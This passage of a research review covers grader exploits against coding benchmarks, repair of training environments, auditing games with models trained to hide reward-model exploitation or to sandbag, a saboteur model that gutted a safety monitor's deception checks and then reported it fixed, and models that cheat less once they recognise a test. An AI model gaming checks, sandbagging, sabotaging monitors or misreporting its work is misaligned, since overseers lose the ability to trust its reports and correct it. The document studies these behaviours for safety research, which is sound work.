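The weaker model's advantage came mostly from being able to read the verifier's code. When the researchers removed the hacker's access to the verifier, Opus 5's final blind success rate on Terminal-Bench was 25.8%, more than twice its 12.1% against the full method. Its verifier-aware success rate was 91.2%. A weak model that can read the code seems to anticipate much of what a stronger blind model will try, but it does much worse against a stronger model that can also read the code.

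The remaining blind exploits are also concentrated in a few tasks. If every attempt had an independent 12.1% chance of success, Opus 5 would have exploited about 32% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but it exploited only 17.6%. A developer could attack the hardened tasks once more with the strongest model available and drop any it exploits, though this would miss exploits that model couldn't find.

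The tests cover a favourable set of tasks. Luna could both solve and hack the 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, and it had the reference solution as a hint when it solved them. The results don't show whether Luna could harden a task that it doesn't understand, and the hardest tasks are the ones developers most need for stronger models. All three attackers were models already available when the researchers ran the tests, rather than future ones, so the gap between attacker and defender may be smaller than the one the method is meant to handle.

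The hacker cannot find some exploits. In one KernelBench task, the agent had to compute averages quickly on a GPU. After the loop made five repairs, GPT-5.6-Terra failed three times to find another exploit, and the system marked the task "robust". Opus 5 then moved the calculation to the CPU and left only trivial work for the GPU. The verifier measured only GPU time, so the program looked very fast. Across the KernelBench tasks, none of Opus 5's blind attacks succeeded after hardening, but 81.1% of its verifier-aware attacks did.

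People also leave exploits behind when they repair graders. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the new version, once without seeing the tests and once with them in view, and it found exploits in 23 of the tasks. One program that was supposed to rewrite search queries contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

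### Repairing the verifier during training

Training an agent against a fixed verifier creates another difficulty. Zhong and colleagues did not tell their outside attackers whether an attack had worked, but reinforcement learning gives the agent that feedback, so it may discover exploits late in training that nobody saw at the start.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) had a second model repair the tasks while a small coding agent trained on them. When a passing solution did something suspicious, such as reading data files it didn't need, the repair model patched the task for later rounds. Across training, repairs reduced the share of attempts that earned their reward by cheating from 36.9% to 0.06%. On separate tasks, the agent trained with repairs found a correct solution within eight tries 46.7% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the agent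 trained without them.

Repairing each task separately before training secured only 9 of 256 tasks, and cheating was as common as with no repairs. But when the researchers copied those early fixes to similar tasks, they secured 192 tasks and cheating fell to 0.05%. Copying fixes therefore reduced cheating more than changing when repairs were made. Repairing during training raised the share of separate tasks solved by another five percentage points, though the margins of error overlap. The early repairs were much less thorough than Zeng and colleagues' loop, so the experiment doesn't show that the loop would miss as much.

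Repairs were much less useful once an agent had learned to cheat. Lu and colleagues began repairing the training tasks of one such agent. Within two updates it had stopped cheating on the repaired tasks, but it still cheated 85.7% of the time on unrepaired ones.

Isolation did not help with 32 tasks whose only fault was having too few tests. In one, the agent had to write code that computes a number from an input, a, but the tests covered only a = 3 and a = 7, and the correct answer for both is 1. The agent learned to return 1 for a = 15 as well, where the correct answer is 5, without touching anything it shouldn't have. The repair model fixed 30 of the 32 tasks by writing more tests.

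### Work that leaves nothing to check

More tests can't help if honest and dishonest work end in the same state. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to destroy a file with `shred`, a program that overwrites the data several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks identical to that of ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that no patch to the verifier can fix this and that the benchmark would need different infrastructure.

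In other tasks, how the agent reaches its answer matters. In one, the agent was told to find suspicious web requests by capturing a program's network traffic. It read the addresses in the program's source code instead, and received full marks because the verifier checked only the addresses in the report. A designer could record the agent's commands or hide the source code. But if the designer decides that reading the source is an acceptable way to find the addresses, the fault is in the instructions rather than the verifier.

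### Depending on a judge

In both versions of the loop, a model mostly decides whether a rewarded attack was an exploit or an honest solution. In the October tests, GPT-5.6-Sol judged every attack, including its own. If a judge mistakes exploits for honest work, the measured attack success rate will be too low. For the original audit, people checked the first 49 tasks that the judge had flagged and found no errors, but this check can't reveal exploits that the judge missed. The main trend doesn't depend on the judge, at least in the June study of Terminal-Bench, where blind attacks fell by more than half with or without its verdicts.

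Judges are less reliable about whether a repair works. Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits on eight tasks, and a judge rated seven of the tasks as repaired. Running the tests against the exploits and the correct fixes confirmed only one of the seven repairs. In a second run, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix, so they would have marked honest work wrong.

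*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, reports that a repair loop fixed 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60. These figures match the second run in the first version of Rajan's paper. In the latest version, three of the 11 tasks are not hackable, and running the tests confirms only two repairs. A bug that gave the test writer the wrong exploits caused part of the shortfall.

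Zeng and colleagues avoid part of this problem by running honest solutions against each patch. But none of their three checks reruns the exploit that the patch is supposed to block, so a useless patch can pass, and the loop relies on later attacks to expose it. Lu and colleagues do rerun the exploit, and they accept a patch only if it makes the flagged solution fail while known correct solutions still pass. This also protects against false alarms. If the flagged solution is actually correct, a patch that rejects it will usually reject other correct solutions too, and so fail the check. In two of their training runs, honest solutions set off 448 repairs, and the checks rejected all of them.

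## Agents that investigate models with planted hidden behaviours

An attacker that breaks a verifier can prove it by running the exploit, but there is no equally simple way to check an audit of a model's behaviour. An auditor will report finding nothing whether the model has no hidden fault or the auditor missed it.

An auditing game removes this doubt by planting the fault. A red team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a blue team that hasn't been told how has to find the misbehaviour. Since the red team knows the answer, it can count what the blue team found, what it missed and what it reported wrongly. Researchers call a model with a planted fault a model organism, the term biologists use for animals such as mice and fruit flies that they study in place of people.

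Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed these games in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted a kind of reward exploitation in their model, which sought high scores from reward models even when this made its answers worse.

### A model trained to please reward models

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt this model from openly available parts. Their *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* also describes the three stages in which Marks's team planted the behaviour.

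In the first stage, the team trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to answers with chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places, film recommendations at the end, or a country's population in brackets after its name. In the second stage, the team trained the model to exploit these biases, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the team trained it to resist questions about what it was doing.

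One of the 52 biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flawed training affects a model's behaviour. This is consistent with the model's secrecy, since admitting that it aims for high scores could lower its score.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage, so the replica had only read about them. It exploited those five anyway. A model that had merely picked up habits would exploit only the biases it had practised, so the replica seems to have learned something closer to a general aim.

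For the replica, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They generated several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how many of the relevant biases it exploited, and paired the two highest with the two lowest. Training only on the high-scoring answers produced a model that was less likely to exploit the five biases it had not practised exploiting.

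*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of auditing tools, reports that three of the four human teams that examined the original model found its hidden objective. The replica's hidden objective may be harder to find through conversation. The original model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when made to write the user's next message, where it may conceal less, and in 11.4% when asked to continue a passage about "the assistant". Both rates were almost zero for the replica.

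The model's activations were more revealing. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a bias, regardless of which one, and also to the documents from the first stage. But the same feature responds to chemistry terms in the original Llama, and nobody has run a game to test whether an auditor would pick it out.

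### What more access bought a human team

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one human team examined the same models twice, with more access the second time. The red team at AISI had trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could. It had also given some of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

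The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, still slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

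Training on one worked example of a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability. Developers can still use this training to remove sandbagging, but auditors can't rely on it to identify which models were sandbagging.

The red team probably accounts for much of the contrast with Anthropic's game, because a blue team's score depends on how well the red team hid the fault as well as on the audit. In a practice round with simpler models, where the red team made little effort to win, transcripts and prompts were mostly enough for the blue team, although it still missed one sandbagging model.

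### Three auditing agents

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the hidden behaviour, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced three auditing agents, each with a different job.

The investigator looks for an unknown fault. It can talk to the target, search the target's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools to try to make sense of the target's activations. In one run, an interpretability tool led it to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the target. It solved Marks's game in 13% of runs. Training-data search and interpretability tools were key to winning, which suggests that an auditor that could only chat with the target would do considerably worse.

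The investigator tended to stick with an early idea, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs would have about a 43% chance of including at least one success. So if "many" means more than four, either the investigators often made the same mistakes or the loop missed some of the right answers.

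Both rates may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent. It took precautions against tailoring the agent to the answer, but a game not used in development would be a better test.

The second agent takes a description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, then writes and runs a test for it. Anthropic counted a test as valid if it could distinguish a model with the planted behaviour from one without it, and 88% of runs met this standard. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The standard is reasonable but not very strict, since a test could pass by detecting a side effect of the planting rather than the behaviour itself.

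The third agent, a red-teamer, holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 35% to 93%. The agent also produces many suspicious transcripts that a person has to read. The detection rate measures recall and doesn't include the time spent on false alarms.

Anthropic also used the agents on real models. In the audit of Claude 4, the red-teaming agent found behaviours that nobody had planted, including what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift towards spiritual themes. This is evidence that the agent isn't limited to finding artificial faults, though the audit can't show how many real faults the agent missed.

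### Fifty-six models to investigate

AuditBench, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues introduced in March 2026, allows broader comparisons. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that have 14 planted behaviours between them. Two of the behaviours concern reward exploitation directly. In one, the model hard-codes the expected outputs when a programming problem is impossible and presents the result as a complete solution. In the other, it writes reward functions with loopholes. The rest range from flattery to a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

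The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model had shown the behaviour. The team's post introducing AuditBench reports that the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations.

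To make the models less likely to confess, the researchers had an automated attacker extract confessions and a second model rewrite them as innocent replies. They trained half of the models only to imitate the rewritten replies, and the other half also to avoid the confessions. The second method worked better, reducing confession rates to about 2% for models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on conversations. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of discouraging confession gives four versions of each behaviour.

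The investigator in these tests ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. After 25,000 tokens of investigation, it submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a judge model matched any of them to the right answer. The researchers ran 16 audits of every target with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 in all. They could not have recruited enough human teams to do this many. The scoring is generous, because one right guess counts as a success even alongside nine wrong ones, so these rates, too, leave out false alarms.

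| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages that the target wrote itself, collected in bulk | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the target's answers, written in bulk | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
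| Summaries from Petri, an agent that tests models in simulated conversations | 30.9% |
| A version of the target with its activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, which means they use only the target's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, the models trained on documents and then given the milder secrecy training. On those models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

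Most of the best tool's gain came from models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because continuing raw text is very close to what those models were trained to do. On models trained on conversations and strictly trained not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The Petri summaries lowered the investigator's overall success rate but could still help it find particular behaviours. With them, it identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. For a planted concern about animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37 with the summaries.

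### Why good evidence goes to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They asked a judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

The investigator often didn't use its tools, or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could give the target raw text to continue, it never did. When it could force the target's opening words, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing. The helper model made up for much of this by generating a wide range of prompts, so the investigator needed less initiative.

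Other tools misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those faults. When it had the Petri summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions as usual. In half of those runs, it used its questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation, which was not among the planted behaviours.

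Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In the model that hard-coded test answers, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. A person looking for reward exploitation might instead have given the model an impossible problem and read its code.

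Part of the gap arises because the judge knew the answer and only had to say whether the evidence pointed to it, whereas the investigator had to work out the answer itself. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator would probably do better, and Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The researchers' best example of an interpretability tool helping is also weaker evidence than it looks. The target model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with another model's descriptions of the target's activations. But two of the black-box tools reached 15. This target was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the tools may suit it unusually well.

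### Three saboteurs among five models

Anthropic audits each new Claude model before release and uses existing models to help build the next ones. A model that sabotaged this development work could do a lot of harm if the audit missed it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lighter version of the audit would catch such a model.

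The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. They instructed it to sabotage the company's work, recorded what it did, and trained new models on the results with the instructions removed. This produced three sabotaging models, one blatant and two trained on examples of subtler sabotage. The researchers call all three overt because none was trained to evade an audit. The set also included two benign models.

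Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur replaced the functions that detected deception and self-preservation with ones that returned nothing, then reported that it had fixed the monitor.

Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

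The auditing agent's summary and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur. The agent had scored and summarised individual transcripts from the other two saboteurs correctly, but the evidence was lost when it combined them. For example, if 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04, which nobody would notice. The benign models also misbehaved more often than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which made small differences harder to see. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had rated as bizarre.

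Bowman's result is unlikely to be luck, since he had found clear sabotage by all three. But three catches out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms in two cases are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78%. Even those limits hold only if future saboteurs resemble these three, which came from the same starting model and similar training. Bowman was also the only auditor, so it's unclear how much of the result is due to the method and how much to his skill.

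Failure would have been more informative than success on this test, because an audit that can't catch a saboteur making no effort to hide is of little use. The audit's success shows that the method can work on such a model, but gives much less reason to expect it to work on one that recognises a test and behaves well during it, or one whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes. Treutlein and colleagues say that catching the second kind might require auditors to study a model's average performance over many tasks, which they hadn't seen their agents do effectively.

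The agent's summary failed on two of the three saboteurs even though the agent had already collected the evidence, and this may be the more useful result. A developer can act on it without waiting for a larger test by having someone read the worst transcripts, even when the average looks good.

### How far planted faults resemble real ones

Researchers plant faults deliberately, usually with a small amount of training on one subject, whereas faults in released models are side effects of much longer and more varied training. If planting a fault leaves traces that ordinary training doesn't, an auditor can succeed by finding those traces.

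Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces of the planted training in 33 model organisms. They gave each model and its version from before that training the same random web text, and compared their activations on the first few words. The differences often pointed to the planted subject, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". An agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only ask questions, and over 30 times better on the details.

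They suspected that the models had learned the narrow subject too thoroughly, and mixing in unrelated training data removed most of the marks. That remedy looks less dependable in Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), *The Model Organism Lottery*. Adding unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

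Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, by seven methods. They adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often whichever method had planted it. Interpretability tools still found the behaviour much more easily with some methods than with others, but no ranking of the methods held across behaviours and tools. The most realistic method, which worked the behaviour into a stage of the model's ordinary training, usually produced some of the models that were hardest to interpret. Models that had learned a behaviour by imitating another model's answers were harder still. One tool identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but 16.3% of the time in the imitators. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to large ones.

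Planting can also make a fault harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. The planting had damaged the models' ability to hold a normal conversation. They retrained all 80 by a gentler method, and a tool that translates activations into words tended to improve more at exposing the rule in models that regained more general ability. An auditor's success rate on planted faults may therefore be too high or too low, and nobody knows how to correct it.

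Red teams can also make a planted behaviour harder to detect than one that arises on its own. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that learned to underperform on its own might plan it in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it.

The case for planted faults is strongest where a method has worked on natural ones too. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on blatant examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small share of the parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour hidden somewhere should need less change to show it openly. They measured this with the ratio

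R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training with a fraction p of the parameters, and e(1) is the same measure with all of them. R near 1 means that a small change was almost as effective as unrestricted training.

The method distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matched controls, which ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do, and it also worked on seven models from AuditBench. Kane and colleagues then tried it on a behaviour nobody had planted: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered this. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and zero for two behaviours the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An auditor still has to guess which behaviour to test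 for, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Planted faults are therefore good for exposing weak audits and comparing tools, provided the comparison covers several ways of planting. A rate such as 42% or 58% is weak evidence of how likely an audit is to find a fault that arose by itself. This difference between planted and natural faults matters especially for reward exploitation, which models often learn through reinforcement learning. Szablewski and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to plant any behaviours, and they think behaviours learned that way may leave different traces. Lu and colleagues' coding agents, which learned to cheat on their own during training, would make a more natural target for the next auditing game.

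## Simulated coding tasks and models that recognise a test

Before releasing a model, a developer has to look for faults that nobody knows yet, whereas in an auditing game somebody knows the right answer. One of the main tools for this pre-release work is Anthropic's Petri, which produced the transcripts in Bowman's audit of the three saboteurs. It stages a situation, such as a debugging job, and records what the model does. Many recent models can tell that the situation is staged, which makes their good behaviour hard to interpret.

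### How Petri runs an audit

A person starts an audit by giving the auditor, a language model, a seed instruction that briefly describes the situation to create and the behaviour to look for. The auditor turns this into a plan. It then writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), invents tools for the target, and sends a first message as a user.

The auditor simulates both the user and the tools. When the target asks to open a file, the auditor makes up the contents. If the target refuses something at turn 12, the auditor can return to turn 8 and try another approach, and the target will have no record of the refusal. At the end, a judge reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as sycophancy and deception. People then read the transcripts that look worst.

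When Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025, it tried 111 seed instructions on 14 models, looking for reward exploitation among other behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions in January. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, an audit lasts up to 30 turns by default. The judge can score 38 qualities from 1 to 10, citing the messages behind each score. Running the whole library of seed instructions on one model typically takes a few hours.

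### A debugging task that no honest agent can finish

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used Petri to look for reward exploitation in five debugging scenarios. One seed instruction describes a program that writes HTML tables but ignores their formatting. A test fails because of this bug, but it also includes a requirement that no change to the code could satisfy. The auditor asks the target to fix the failure without changing the tests.

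In the calendar example, one line of the test might require February 2028 to have 29 days while another requires 30. The target can add the missing leap-year rule, but the test will still fail. An honest target would tell the user that the test contradicts itself. A dishonest one could delete the second line, or write a function that returns 29 on the first call and 30 on the second.

An impossible test makes the judge's work easier, because no honest solution can pass. The judge in this study looked for changes to the tests, hard-coded answers and similar tricks, and it counted attempts even if they failed or the target later reversed them. It didn't count cases where the user had given permission or had applied pressure with a phrase like "do whatever it takes".

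If the target answers honestly by asking about the impossible test, the auditor's seed instruction is to reword the request and see whether other phrasings lead to cheating. The audit ends once one does. Kissane and colleagues scored only the last path the auditor tried, so their cheating rate measures how often a persistent auditor gets the target to cheat, which can be much higher than the rate on a first request.

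### Bloom and Dish

Petri's ability to go back helps with finding a behaviour but makes it harder to measure how common the behaviour is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a companion tool for measurement. A researcher describes one behaviour, and an agent writes many scenarios that might bring it out. Another agent plays out each scenario without going back, and a judge scores how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10.

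Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models instructed to behave oddly. It distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. The exception was the model instructed to promote itself, which the ordinary model did about as often. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked 40 transcripts much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86.

Bloom's rates depend heavily on which model runs the scenarios. In one test, a model instructed to show a quirk scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 ran the scenarios, but about 6 points higher when other models ran them. A Bloom rate is therefore more useful for comparing models under identical settings than for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in actual use.

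Petri 3.0 integrated Bloom and added Dish, which addresses the artificial set-up. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it wanted Petri to be independent of any AI developer.

According to Meridian Labs' *Dish* documentation, the tool runs the target inside Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, which are programs for using coding agents. The target gets the program's real system prompt and tools, and the auditor plays the user. A researcher can also load a real project, so that the target opens files that weren't written for the test. Dish includes its own scenarios for reward exploitation.

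### Why good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Suppose a model cheats in 30% of its ordinary work but only 2% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of audits, the auditor will measure a cheating rate of 4.8%, and the developer would think the model is fairly honest even though it cheats about six times as often when people use it.

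A model could behave this way deliberately to hide its faults, or it may have learned in training that an obvious temptation is usually a test. Recognising a test could also raise the measured rate, if the model misbehaves more because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The researcher took an environment in which Claude Fable 5.2 often used a forbidden shortcut, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%.

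Everything else stayed the same, so the line probably caused the drop in Fable 5.2's rate. But peralice made the comparison in only one environment and calls the work very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it notice the test on its own. The line may have worked partly as a warning that somebody would check for cheating.

Fable 5.2 had seemed unusually honest, cheating about 10% of the time in environments that peralice was developing to tempt models into cheating, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan, however, measured the same rate for both models. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with an exploitable grader, it exploited the grader. Fable 5.2 may therefore be more likely to exploit ordinary scoring flaws than obvious traps.

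### How often an audit passes for real work

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This misses cases where a model recognises the test but doesn't write that down. Researchers can also show a model a transcript afterwards and ask whether it came from a test. When Kissane and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was sometimes highly confident that real coding sessions were tests.

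Their preferred measure, which builds on earlier work by Souly and colleagues, uses pairs. A judge sees an audit transcript next to a transcript of real use, knows that one of them is a test, and has to say which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit:

W = (pairs in which the judge picks the audit) / (all pairs)

If the judge compares an audit with 25 real transcripts and picks the audit 8 times, W is 32%. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would guess, and W would be about 50%.

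Kissane and colleagues ran each of the five impossible-test scenarios ten times, with Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. They paired the audit transcripts with real ones from Kissane's own use of Claude Code. With ordinary Petri, the judge misidentified the audit as the real session in 4.6% of pairs. The rate rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code that it could copy or adapt.

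Prompts and tools without the code also helped substantially. In one scenario examined more closely, the judge was much less likely to flag an audit with these resources as "too clean". It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real project is harder for the auditor to keep track of than an invented one. Code with little connection to the scenario helped only slightly less, though the auditor was more likely to ignore it and invent its own.

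The library did better than an earlier remedy from Petri 2.0, a filter that blocks implausible messages and has the auditor rewrite them. Combined with improved seed instructions, the filter reduced stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone reduced it by 37.2% and the instructions alone by 21.7%.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), researchers tested Dish on 12 coding scenarios they wrote and a rephrased version of each. Dish made the audits more realistic for all five target models. Results improved further when the auditor also revised each message several times, using the target model's criticism of how realistic the message looked, but the win rate stayed below 50%.

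Other researchers start from real sessions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) begins each audit with a public coding session, which the auditor then continues. Anthropic did something similar for Claude Mythos 5 with internal sessions. The early part of such an audit should contain no artificial details, but the auditor still has to invent the rest.

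### Why the cheating rate barely moved

The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, one might expect it to cheat more as the tests became harder to recognise. The result is some evidence that recognising tests does not have a large effect on how often this model cheats, but it doesn't rule out such an effect.

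The judge still identified the audit in about two thirds of pairs, so the target may have recognised many of the improved audits too. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might need to be almost certain that it is in real use before it behaves differently. If so, replacing an obvious test with a fairly obvious one would not change the model's behaviour.

With 50 audits in each condition, the experiment was also too small to detect a moderate change. If about half of the audits contained cheating, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points would not usually be statistically significant. The auditor's persistence could also have hidden a difference, since an auditor that keeps rewording its request may eventually get the target to cheat whether or not the target is suspicious.

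A low win rate doesn't show that the target noticed anything. The judge knows that one of its two transcripts is a test and can compare them, while the target has only its own conversation and nobody has asked it to look for signs of a test. Raising the win rate makes a test harder to recognise, but that may not matter much if the target wasn't suspicious.

Results from other models are mixed. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was known for cheating often, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, though the margins of error were wide. In the later study that tested Dish, having the auditor revise its messages slightly raised the scores for worrying behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and slightly lowered them in GPT-5.5. That study looked at misbehaviour in general, and its researchers suspect that more realistic users are harder for the Claude models to refuse. So when a model behaves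 differently in a more realistic audit, the cause may not be its awareness of being tested.

The design by peralice tests awareness more cleanly because it changes only the cue, not the task. We would learn more about awareness by repeating it across many environments and models than by improving realism again.

### Why dramatic scenarios stay recognisable

Real code helps little when the scenario itself is implausible. Kissane and colleagues also tested a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4, while working through small programming jobs, was alerted that a new model would replace it and had the means to stop the shutdown. With the library of real resources, the win rate was still close to zero. Rewriting the seed instruction with more realistic detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

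A better simulation can remove signs of a test that come from the environment, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, but not those that come from the task itself. For example, testing whether a model resists shutdown requires both a threat to its existence and the power to prevent it, and a model rarely gets both in real use. Impossible tests look less suspicious because real projects do contain broken tests, which is probably why using real code helped so much in those scenarios.

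Making a temptation less obvious also makes it easier to miss. When Anthropic moved temptations to later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Some appeared, from the transcripts, to have missed or ignored the opportunity. An auditor who looked only at the scores might have concluded that these models were better behaved.

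Models can also mistake dramatic but real situations for tests. Sonnet 4.5 judged real conversations involving harmful requests to be less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. If a model treats a real emergency as a test, its behaviour in a staged emergency may be a better guide to its behaviour in a real one than the low win rate suggests. But when Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful conversations, the models mentioned a possible test only about 1% of the time. They were probably much less suspicious when nobody had asked them to look for a test, although they may not have mentioned every suspicion.

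### How the judge and the comparison affect the measure

A realism win rate is hard to interpret unless the judge is named. A weak judge that guesses will give even a crude audit a rate near 50%, so a high rate can be due to a poor judge. Kissane and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 as judges of the same audits and found a dramatic difference in how well they spotted the test. The choice of target model made no notable difference. An auditor who wants to know what a particular target might notice should probably use a judge at least as capable as that target.

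The choice of real transcripts matters just as much. Kissane's coding sessions were mostly low-stakes work, so a judge could often identify the audit by picking the transcript with more at stake. To reduce this problem in the shutdown scenario, the researchers used a mixed set of 30 transcripts: ten coding sessions, ten chats with harmful requests, and ten chats with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. This made high stakes a less reliable clue, but most of the transcripts were chats, which looked less like the work of a coding agent.

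Judges can also exploit the comparison by picking the transcript that differs most from the others, without judging realism. The researchers first asked a judge to find one audit among many real transcripts. It sometimes relied on the audit being much longer than the rest, although real conversations can be long and tests can be short. Showing only two transcripts at a time should make this harder, but it probably still happens because there are just 25 or 30 real transcripts, from a few sources.

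### Automated audits in system cards

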